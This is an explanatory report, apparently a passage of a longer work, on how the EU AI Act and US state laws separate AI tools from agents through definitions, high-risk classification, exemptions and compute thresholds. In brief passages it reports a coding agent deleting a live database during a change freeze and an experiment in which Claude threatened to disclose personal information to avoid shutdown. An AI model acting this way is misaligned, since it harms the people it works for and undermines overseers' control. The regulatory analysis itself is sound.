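# How regulators draw the line between AI tools and autonomous agents

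## What the line is and why firms care which side they fall on

Many laws, technical standards and purchasing rules treat software that helps a person do a job differently from software that does the job by itself, though both may run on the same artificial intelligence (AI). A program that drafts replies to customers for an employee to check is a tool in the ordinary sense, while one that answers the customers, issues the refunds and closes the complaints is closer to a member of staff. Rule-makers have often wanted more safeguards around the second kind. Nobody can tell from the software alone where helping ends and acting begins, so legislators, courts and standards bodies have had to choose a wording. That wording determines which firms must test their products, keep records or answer for harm.

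### Models, systems and agents

In early 2023, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which is an *AI model*, the component that training produces. It consists of an architecture and a very large number of learned values, and it can turn one text into another. ChatGPT is an *AI system*, the usable product that OpenAI made by adding an interface and other software to the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, finds the boundary between the two terms vague in many of them, and proposes drawing it between the trained model and the product built around it. The European Union's AI Act rests on a similar division. Under recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

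If a traveller asks a chatbot to compare flights, it returns text, and the traveller still has to buy the ticket. *SB 1106* (2026), a state bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes software that also makes the purchase. Companies such as Expedia and Kayak are testing or releasing products that take travel dates, a price range and a card number, watch the prices and pay for the booking. Such a product is an *AI agent*, an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on its surroundings through tools such as a browser, code or a payment account. The model inside may be the same one that powers the chatbot, but the agent has more tools and permission to use them.

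The related term "agentic AI" causes confusion. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, tried to distinguish it from "AI agents" in a February 2026 working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. The paper describes AI agents as able to "perceive and act upon their environment with a degree of autonomy", using whatever tools a goal requires and adjusting when inputs or circumstances change. In the paper, agentic AI usually means "systems composed of multiple co-ordinated AI agents", which split a job into tasks, share them out, and can "pursue complex objectives autonomously over extended periods" with "minimal human supervision". The OECD's web summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, warns that the two terms are not interchangeable, but people still use them that way. The California bill's author, for example,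 wrote of "agentic artificial intelligence systems, also known as AI agents", so anyone reading a rule has to check which meaning its drafters intended.

Neither of these definitions is legally binding. Legislators copy the OECD's older definition of an AI system, which dates from 2019 and which member countries revised on 8 November 2023. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It adds that AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". The OECD's *What is AI?* (2024) explains that a system is more autonomous the less it needs people in order to learn or act. Sun and colleagues traced most regulatory and standards definitions back to the OECD's texts. The final wording of the EU's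 Act converged on the revised version, and California's legislature adapted its 2024 definition mainly from it.

The phrase about autonomy describes a range and sets no threshold, so a program that waits for a click at every turn and a program that runs unattended for a week are both AI systems. Sun and colleagues discuss credit-scoring software. Under the OECD's 2019 scheme, the bank employee who grants or refuses the loan can count as part of the system, and people usually call such arrangements AI with a low level of autonomy. Adding a person to the process therefore doesn't take a firm's software outside the definition, and a legislator who wants heavier duties for software that acts alone has to write a further test.

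Before 2023, the OECD text described AI systems as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The OECD dropped those words because readers might take them to mean a single system whose autonomy changes over time. The EU's AI Act still contains them, and they could now plausibly be read to describe a product whose autonomy the customer can adjust.

### Wrong answers and wrong actions

A wrong answer usually does harm only after someone acts on it, and that person may notice the mistake first, but an agent's mistake can do harm directly. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when, by his account, it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives. He had already imposed a freeze on all changes. The California committee concludes from such cases that people have to worry about whether an agent chooses suitable actions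 and uses its tools safely, as well as whether its output is accurate.

Small errors can also pile up over a long run. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and finished the month at a loss. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. These are anecdotes about 2025 products and don't show how often present agents fail, but they do show how errors can pile up when nobody checks each step. *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a chair of the International AI Safety Report,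 making the same point about agents that work for hours or days: "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight."

Autonomy alone is still a poor measure of danger. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* reports the example of a thermostat from the February 2026 paper. A thermostat runs all winter without help, but that is no reason to regulate it like an AI recruiting tool. A family can lose its mortgage because of a program that only prints a number, if the bank always follows that number.

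### A hiring assistant in three set-ups

For example, a software company might sell a hiring assistant to a supermarket chain that has 300 applications for ten jobs. The software company is the *provider*, the firm that develops the system and puts it on the market, and the chain is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The chain can choose how to set the product up, but the model is the same in every setup.

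In the summary set-up, the assistant condenses each application to half a page. A manager reads the summaries, opens the full application when she wants to, and decides whom to invite.

In the scoring set-up, the assistant gives every applicant a score and proposes an invitation or a rejection. Nothing goes out until the manager clicks "approve".

In the self-acting set-up, the assistant rejects applicants and books interviews in the manager's calendar itself. She meets the people who are left.

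According to PPC Land, the OECD's paper distinguishes four levels of "action autonomy". At the lowest, the system recommends and only a human decides whether to act, as with the summaries. At the second, it proposes an action and waits for approval, as with the scores. At the third, it goes ahead unless a person stops it. The hiring assistant would belong here if it sent its rejections at midnight and the manager could cancel them until then. At the highest, the system acts entirely on its own.

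The scale records the formal arrangement, however, which can mislead. If the manager approves all 300 proposals in ten minutes, or two seconds each, the scores determine who gets an interview, even though the chain's process chart still shows a human decision. If she reads every application and often disagrees with the proposals, she makes the decision, even though the software and the button are the same. The summary set-up can also influence the outcome, since a summary that omits the reason for a two-year career gap may get an applicant rejected without any score.

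### What hangs on the answer

Firms save money when their systems fall on the less regulated side of a line. The vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). Gardhouse and colleagues note that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to systems in its "high-risk" class. Depending on the infringement, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *AI Act User Friendly Version* by the Portuguese law firm VdA. The California committee notes that in American law, too, a firm's compliance obligations and liability can depend on whether a statute covers it.

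Marketing often gives vendors the opposite incentive. A supermarket chain buys a hiring assistant to save its managers' time, and the assistant saves less time if a person must carefully review its output. A vendor therefore has reason to tell customers that the product runs by itself while telling regulators that a person makes the decisions.

### Five kinds of test

Rule-writers who want to separate helping from acting have five kinds of test available:

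- *Intended purpose*: the rule depends on what the maker says the product is for in its instructions, marketing and technical documents.
- *Construction*: the rule depends on how developers built the product, for instance whether they used machine learning or how much computing power they spent on training.
- *Capability and permission*: the rule depends on what the product can do, or what its operator lets it do, such as running code or spending money.
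- *Human involvement*: the rule depends on what a person does before a decision takes effect, which may be nothing, a click or a fresh look at the case.
- *Effect*: the rule depends on what the outcome does to people, such as costing someone a job, a loan or a home.

The list adapts an older one. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argued that the term "AI" is too broad and vague to define a law's scope, and that lawmakers should use the sources of risk instead. He sorted these into how a system is made, what it is used for and what it can do. The capabilities included making decisions without human involvement and making decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. To illustrate significance, he compared a virtual assistant that reminds its user of friends' birthdays with one that can buy products.

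It makes sense to take human involvement and effect out of the capability group because neither is a property of the software. The supermarket's manager can become more or less careful without the vendor changing the code, and the same score matters far more when a firm uses it to decide who gets a job than when it uses it to sort a mailing list.

Schuett found no single kind of test sufficient and recommended combining them, and lawmakers do. California's inventory of state agency software uses a definition of "high-risk automated decision system" that covers systems that "assist or replace" human discretionary decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, including decisions about employment. This definition combines a test of human involvement with a test of effect, and the first is easy to meet because a system only has to assist with a decision.

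Schuett also listed six requirements for a good legal definition. It should cover neither too much nor too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. All six are sensible, but none covers the possibility that firms may change their products in response to the definition.

### Relabelling

*Relabelling* means changing a system's description, paperwork or nominal set-up so that a rule no longer applies, without changing what the system does. For example, a rule might cover hiring software only if it decides without a person. The vendor of the self-acting assistant could add a screen with an "approve all" button and change the brochure from "automated recruiter" to "decision support". The manager would press the button every morning and the same applicants would be rejected, but the vendor would argue that the rule no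 longer covers its product.

The vendor could also actually change the product. It could remove the assistant's power to send rejections and show the manager each application beside its score, and the chain could give her the time and authority to disagree. This would prevent some mistaken rejections. Even if the vendor made the changes only to escape the rule, a regulator would have no reason to object, because the product is safer and the lighter duties match the lower risk. The problem arises when a vendor can earn the same lighter duties by adding the new button as by changing the process. Computer scientists study this problem formally as *strategic classification*.

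Real disputes are messier than the invented one. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. When regulators objected on privacy grounds, the company replied that its recognition algorithm was a neutral model, technically separate from its database. Sun and colleagues use the case to show how much room for argument an unclear boundary between model and system leaves. They add that Clearview could keep operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia mainly because privacy laws differed. Describing the parts separately does not change whom the assembled product can identify, and in that respect the company's argument resembles relabelling, though it may be accurate as engineering.

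An added approval step is harder to judge from outside, because the same button can be a real safeguard or a sham. To tell which, a regulator would need to know what the manager sees before she clicks, how long she spends on each applicant and how often she overrules the score. The vendor and the supermarket chain have that information, but a brochure is unlikely to include it.

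## The EU AI Act: agents without a category of their own

The European Union finished its AI Act in 2024, before AI agents had become common products, and the Act has no separate category for them. A firm that sells an agent has to work out whether it meets the Act's definition of an AI system and, if so, whether it is high-risk. Nearly every agent meets the definition. Whether it is high-risk depends mainly on its maker's stated purpose for it, and much less on how much it does by itself.

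### Seven elements and a low threshold

Article 3(1) defines an AI system in much the same words as the OECD. The European Commission's guidelines, first issued in February 2025 and finalised that July, split the definition into seven elements. Six are required: a machine, some autonomy, an objective, inference, outputs, and the ability of those outputs to influence a physical or virtual environment. The seventh, adaptiveness, is optional. A system "may" keep learning after release, but one that never changes also qualifies.

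Most of these elements exclude very few systems. Any computer, including a quantum computer, counts as a machine. An objective can be unwritten, as long as an observer could deduce it from the system's behaviour.

The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" names no threshold, but the Commission reads a very low one into it. Recital 12 requires "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and the Commission takes this to exclude only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that needs an employee to type in every input still meets the threshold if it produces an output that no person controlled or specified exactly. All three set-ups of the supermarket's hiring assistant therefore meet it, since even the half-page summary is text that nobody dictated. The Commission calls the level of autonomy an important consideration only when a provider is designing human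 oversight and other safeguards.

The requirement to infer excludes more software. It depends on how a system was built: the developers must have used machine learning or encoded expert knowledge from which the system draws conclusions. Recital 12 leaves out software that only executes rules written by people. The Commission's examples of excluded software include ordinary spreadsheets, databases that sort records by fixed criteria, sales dashboards that make no recommendations, and a forecast that uses last week's average temperature as tomorrow's. They also include a chess program that searches through moves and rates positions by fixed rules of thumb. The definition therefore covers a machine-learning system that gives a manager one score to read, but not this chess program, which chooses all its moves without human help.

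The Commission's exclusion for mathematical optimisation software mentions linear and logistic regression. Lenders have long used logistic regression to score borrowers, so a bank might argue that its scorecard is not an AI system. But the Commission's examples, weather simulations and the allocation of satellite bandwidth, have little to do with lending, and the Act expressly lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Vendors of today's agents could hardly use the argument, because the language models inside them are built with machine learning.

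The guidelines distinguish recommendations from decisions, which is close to the distinction between helping and acting. A recruitment system that suggests a candidate for people to evaluate produces a recommendation, which becomes a decision if the system applies it automatically. But Article 3(1) lists both as outputs of an AI system, so the difference does not affect whether the Act applies.

### The Commission's answer on agents

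The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, published by its help desk for firms with questions about the Act, gives the official position. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and it usually has an interface, which makes it an AI system. The Act's definitions of both are "sufficient to cover AI agents", and both sets of rules apply. The Commission says "typically" because the Act does not define an agent.

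Some of these rules apply whether or not the agent is high-risk. Article 5 prohibits harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and the Commission notes that providers may have to build safeguards into their agents to comply. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has imposed transparency duties on agents that interact with people or generate content. The Commission can also consider autonomy and tool use when deciding whether the underlying model poses a "systemic risk", a finding that brings duties for the model's developer.

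The Commission holds that the existing rules apply to agents, which leaves open how well those rules suit them. It describes its regulatory thinking about agents as "only preliminary". Its AI Office is monitoring the field and has invited bids for technical work that includes testing agents' safety and security.

### High-risk uses and the stated purpose

Under Article 6, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. One applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Under this route, a system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product.

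The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the listed uses within those areas count. Under employment, the list includes software for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

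Whether a system has one of these uses depends on its *intended purpose*, which Article 3(12) defines by the provider's own materials. These include advertising, so a vendor that promotes an "automated recruiter" cannot rely on cautious wording in its technical file. The provider has to make this assessment before it puts the system on the market, possibly before anyone uses it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, is the most detailed official reading of these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In its guide *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the compliance vendor Secure Privacy nevertheless expects national authorities to use them as a starting point. The Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt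 a final version by the end of 2026.

Under the draft, adding human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system under Annex III, because it doesn't change the purpose or area for which the provider intends the system. A vendor therefore cannot take its hiring assistant out of the high-risk class by adding an "approve all" button. Article 14 already requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so the provider must give its customers a way to supervise the software.

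In one of the draft's examples, a tool ranks applicants and presents the "top 5 candidates" to recruiters, who can override it. The European Commission classes the tool as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. The supermarket's scoring and self-acting set-ups are therefore both high-risk, even though a manager approves every rejection in the scoring set-up and sees none in the self-acting one.

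### Four exemptions

Article 6(3) allows a provider to exempt a system that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III. The provider needs to show only that the system meets one of four conditions. The Commission interprets these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also interprets all four in light of a general requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

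A system qualifies for the exemption if it performs a *narrow procedural task*. Sorting school applications by the grade each child applies for is such a task, and so is converting scanned visa documents into text, filing them in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates. If the visa software also labelled documents "useful" or "less useful", or ranked them, it would no longer qualify, because that involves judgement.

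A system may also *improve the result of a completed human activity*. A person must first finish the work and reach a result, which the software may then refine, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report or linking its conclusions to the evidence. The Commission points out that the legislature chose the word "improve" rather than "review". Software that checks an official's decision and proposes a substantially different one is outside the exemption, as is any improvement that alters the legal or economic position of the person concerned.

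The exemption for *detecting decision-making patterns* gives software a somewhat larger role. Recital 53 gives the example of a system that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading. The exemption allows the system to compare a finished assessment with earlier ones and report a discrepancy, which can lead a person to change the result. It does not allow the system to derive its own criteria from past decisions and propose a new assessment. Any change requires "proper human review", which the Commission interprets as a comprehensive re-examination of what the first assessor considered, together with the software's findings.

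Finally, a system may perform a *preparatory task* before an assessment, such as indexing or searching files. Software that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines can qualify for the exemption because it does not evaluate the case itself. If it makes a specific recommendation about the case, the Commission considers its role decisive and the exemption unavailable.

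The draft's hiring examples follow the same reasoning, and the classes do not track how much the software does alone:

| Software | What it does | Class in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Interview scheduler | Proposes times from people's calendars and sends reminders | Exempt |
| Acknowledgement emails | Writes to each applicant by name | Exempt |
| Credential check | Looks up a lawyer's bar membership and passes problems to staff | Exempt |
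| Ranking tool | Scores applicants for recruiters, who decide | High-risk |
| Background check | Labels applicants low, medium or high risk before a caseworker's review | High-risk |

The draft distinguishes software that shapes a decision about a person from software that does not. A program can therefore email thousands of applicants unsupervised and stay exempt, while one that only produces a ranking is high-risk. In the background-check example, human review is formally part of the process, but the Commission disregards it because in practice the labels heavily influence who advances.

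The supermarket's summary set-up is harder to classify. The Commission exempts software that organises the information in CVs into a searchable database, and it suggests that a tool displaying an unaltered employment history may fall outside Annex III. A half-page summary goes further because it has to leave something out. The draft treats analysis that influences access to later stages as filtering, and names competence profiles that condition shortlisting as an example. A vendor could more easily defend a summary that reproduces dates and job titles than one that opens by calling the applicant a strong communicator.

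### Profiling, split systems and self-assessment

A system that meets one of the four conditions still loses the exemption if it performs *profiling*. The Act borrows the term from EU data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve prediction or judgement. Hiring software can rarely use the exemption, since a tool that judges applicants will normally profile them. The rule also protects employees. The Commission describes software that searches a company's recruitment decisions for deviations from past patterns. Such software could otherwise qualify for an exemption, but loses it because it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

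A vendor might try to avoid these limits by splitting its product into separate modules for extracting facts from applications, matching them to the job description and sending the letters, then claiming an exemption for each. Under the draft, authorities would assess such "split architectures" as a whole if the parts together materially influence a decision about an individual. The Commission explicitly extends this to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Functions that are genuinely separable can still be exempt.

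The wording on agents needs clarifying before the final version. One paragraph withdraws the exemptions where the linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A later one, read literally, withdraws them from any component of an agentic system. A scheduler that is exempt as a separate program would then become high-risk as part of an agent, even if it did the same work. The later paragraph also refers back to a paragraph on an unrelated subject.

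The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies, and even a wrong assessment stands until somebody challenges it. Before release, the provider must write down the system's intended purpose, why Annex III covers it, which exemption it claims and why the system does no profiling. It must also register the system in an EU database, where the Commission encourages customers to look it up. National market surveillance authorities can ask for the assessment, re-examine the classification, demand corrections and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

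### An agent that nobody sold for hiring

The arrangement is hardest to apply when the product has no particular purpose. Suppose a vendor sells a general office agent that can read files, use a browser and send emails, and its terms of service forbid use in recruitment. The supermarket chain gives it the 300 applications anyway and tells it to invite the best 30 people.

Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, before the European Commission's draft, it was unclear whether a vendor's own description was enough to keep such an agent out of the high-risk class, or whether authorities could look at how customers used it. The Commission now proposes to examine everything the vendor publishes. If the vendor presents the agent as useful for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes them, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.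 A ban in the terms of service does not keep the agent out of the high-risk class if the vendor's examples or product positioning promote the banned use. If the vendor's website shows the agent sorting CVs, the agent is high-risk from the day it goes on sale, and the vendor has the provider's duties.

A more careful vendor could clearly exclude recruitment in its contracts, manuals and advertising. Under the draft's reasoning, its agent would then probably stay outside the high-risk class. The passage concerns the vendor's materials and does not require the agent to refuse to rank applicants or the vendor to check how customers use the agent.

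Under Article 25(1), a customer or other firm takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems. If the supermarket chain has changed the agent's purpose to recruitment, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then manage the system's risks, draw up technical documentation, ensure accuracy and robustness, provide for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements.

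A supermarket chain can hardly do this without help from the firm that built the agent. Article 25(2) requires the original provider to help, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, specifies what that help includes. The amended text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), mentions technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But the original provider doesn't have to give any of this help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become a high-risk one. A vendor that clearly excludes high-risk uses can therefore keep its agent out of the high-risk class and also avoid having to help a customer that ignores the exclusion.

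This result is defensible because the vendor cannot foresee every use of a general tool, and the chain chose to use it on job applicants after a plain warning. A customer that understood the consequences would also have a strong reason to buy proper recruitment software. But many customers will not know that typing an instruction into an office agent could make them the provider of a high-risk system, and those that do know may lack the documents they need to comply.

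It is also unclear whether typing the instruction is enough to change the agent's intended purpose. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider states, and has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside that purpose. A chain that builds a permanent recruitment workflow around the agent has surely changed its purpose, but a manager who pastes in thirty CVs on one occasion may only have misused it. In that case, it is hard to say who, if anyone, has the provider's duties. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that will cover the three situations in more detail.

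Article 25(4) might cause another dispute within the supply chain, since it requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. A vendor seems unlikely to sign such an agreement for a use that its terms prohibit. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, observes more generally that AI supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles laid down in the Act. An agent may combine one firm's model, another's interface and tools from several more, while the customer decides which accounts to connect.

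### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

None of this has been tested in practice, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

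The legislature gave its reasons in the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the official text of the Omnibus. Technical standards and the national bodies meant to oversee compliance were both late, which made the burden on firms heavier than expected. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

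The Omnibus adds three paragraphs on product safety to Article 6 but leaves paragraphs 3 and 4 unchanged. The four exemptions therefore remain, and a provider that exempts its own system must still document its reasons and register the system in the EU database. Without this registration, regulators would have no ready list of providers that had exempted their systems. The Omnibus also gives the AI Office a wider enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

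The new paragraphs on product safety narrow the other route into the high-risk class. Software that only assists users, improves performance or automates a task, without any bearing on safety, is not a safety component. Under Recital 7, the provider determines whether its system has a safety function. That rule alone would let a manufacturer avoid the high-risk class by describing its software as a convenience feature. The legislature therefore added that a system is a safety component, regardless of its stated purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety. Annex III has no such test of effect for a general-purpose agent whose maker has ruled out its use in hiring but whose errors deprive people of jobs.

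### Does a neutral definition age better?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents undermine three of the Act's assumptions: that a system has a definable boundary when it goes on sale, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that the law can divide responsibility among firms with distinct roles. An agent's risks depend heavily on the tools and accounts that a customer connects to it, and the developer of the underlying model cannot foresee them all. Gardhouse and colleagues call the Act's approach "artifact-centric", meaning that it regulates the model or the system as an object when much of the danger comes from how people deploy it.

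Gardhouse and colleagues find that the duties also fit agents badly. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent. Accuracy presupposes a standard of correctness, which exists for a system that recognises images but not for many of the tasks that people give to agents. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude had a broad goal and access to the emails of a simulated company. After the emails revealed a plan to shut it down, it produced a threat to disclose personal information unless the company cancelled the plan. The model had identified its goal correctly, and the failure was in the means it used, which a measure of accuracy would not detect. The researchers think robustness is the Article 15 requirement that comes closest to the problem, though it is hard to achieve in practice.

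Many agents, however, fall outside the high-risk rules, so Article 15 does not apply to them. An AI travel agent with access to a credit card does nothing listed in Annex III, and a coding agent that deletes a customer's business database would usually be outside the list as well.

Defenders of the Act can cite recital 12, under which the definition of an AI system should be flexible enough to accommodate rapid technological change. The European Commission adds that the reference to autonomy concerns a system's ability to interact with its surroundings and does not favour any particular technique. Article 3(1) has so far covered the new agents without an amendment, which supports this approach. A special category would have required a legal definition of "agent" while the word's meaning was still changing, and vendors could have avoided the category by removing a tool or adding a confirmation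 step. The Commission can also update the more specific parts of the law. It must review Annex III every year and, under certain conditions, can add or remove uses and change the four exemptions.

This argument is a convincing defence of Article 3(1), and Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the definition covers most agents, but it is a much weaker defence of Article 6. The definition has aged well partly because it distinguishes so little between systems. The Act relies mostly on intended purpose to do that, and a general agent may have no specific purpose until a customer gives it a task. Adding uses to Annex III will not help much when the agent's maker disclaims them all. The May draft partly addresses this by treating broad marketing as a broad purpose, but the obvious response for vendors is to exclude the high-risk uses throughout their documents and keep selling the same agent.

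The Omnibus's ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent would be harder to avoid in this way. It also covers systems sold for other purposes. A provider breaks the rule if its system's design or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken reasonable technical measures to prevent them. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. Under an equivalent rule for agents, a vendor would have to take reasonable steps to stop its product from ranking job applicants. That would be harder to enforce than the image ban, because ranking applicants can look much like ranking suppliers or sales leads, and an authority would have to test the safeguards instead of reading the vendor's marketing material.

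## General-purpose models: lines drawn by computing power

The EU AI Act also regulates the general-purpose models inside AI systems. For these, it relies on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer's computers performed in training. California and New York use a similar count to determine which developers they regulate. The count does not depend on whether a model helps a person or acts on its own. The supermarket's hiring assistant, for example, runs on the same model in all three set-ups, so the model falls on the same side of every threshold whether it writes summaries or sends rejections. The thresholds still matter for agents because they determine which developers must test what their models can do once someone gives them tools.

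### Why lawmakers count operations

The Act's definition requires a general-purpose model to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Developers can't easily check whether their models do, and the European Commission considers it unfeasible to list the tasks. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore use training compute, the total number of operations used in training, as a proxy. Training compute combines the number of parameters (the values that a model learns) with the amount of training data, and providers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for generality and capability but the most suitable one at present.

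Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, because large runs take planning and they allocate the chips in advance. This lets a regulator require notification before release, and even before training ends, whereas capability tests can't be run until there is a model.

Training compute is also hard to manipulate. A vendor can easily change how it describes a product, but to reduce training compute it has to use a smaller model or less data, which usually makes the product worse. It could report a false figure, but that figure would have to match its records of chips and running time.

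### The thresholds in the EU, California and New York

In the EU, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The European Commission treats this test as indicative because it can be wrong in either direction. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if it falls below the threshold. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with only 600 million parameters exceeds the threshold because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens (fragments of text). A model six times as large falls below it because it was trained on far less text.

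The higher EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended in July 2026, a model above this threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as a model with systemic risk. The Act defines these capabilities as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass the threshold. It can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot use safeguards to argue that the model should leave the class, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk.

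California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, sets a threshold ten times as high. It covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes these as developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

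New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now has the same two conditions. The original version applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing, and to models derived from them through *distillation*, or training one model on another's outputs. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law drops the cost condition and the provision on distillation. It also uses California's revenue test, instead of spending on compute, to decide which developers are large.

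| Rule | Training compute | Further condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Over 10^23 FLOP (indication) | Generates language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU, systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | None | The above, plus model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
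| California, frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | None | Incident reports and some other duties |
| California and New York, large frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue | The above, plus a published safety framework |

The revenue condition spares small developers, but revenue is a poor measure of a developer's resources. A new company could raise billions from investors, train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sell almost nothing in its first year. California would classify it as a frontier developer but not a large one, however capable its model was.

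### A worked example

For most large language models, the usual estimate of training compute is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to correct the parameters during training takes about four more.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the calculation is:

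6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is 63 times the lower EU threshold, 63% of the higher one and about 6% of the American one. Under the Act, the developer would have to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, but the model would not be presumed to pose a systemic risk.

The European Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. At the speed and 50% utilisation the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip, this training run would take about 3.5 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 15 days. A developer that reported a tenth of the true figure would need to explain what the chips did for the rest of the time. Using lower numerical precision doesn't reduce the total, because every operation counts equally.

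Training often continues after the main run. Training the example model on another 8.8 trillion tokens would bring it to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The developer might instead have the model generate 10 trillion tokens of practice problems and solutions, then train it on the best trillion. If the generated text is not public, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all of it, including the discarded text. Generating the text takes 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP and training on the part kept takes 0.42 × 10^24, which raises the total to about 8.1 × 10^24. A second round of the same size would raise it to 9.9 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

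The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error in compute estimates, so a model honestly reported at 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, could have used almost 1.3 × 10^25. The total also excludes some compute, such as the operations used for safety tests, failed experiments and separate models that grade outputs during training.

### Designation below the threshold

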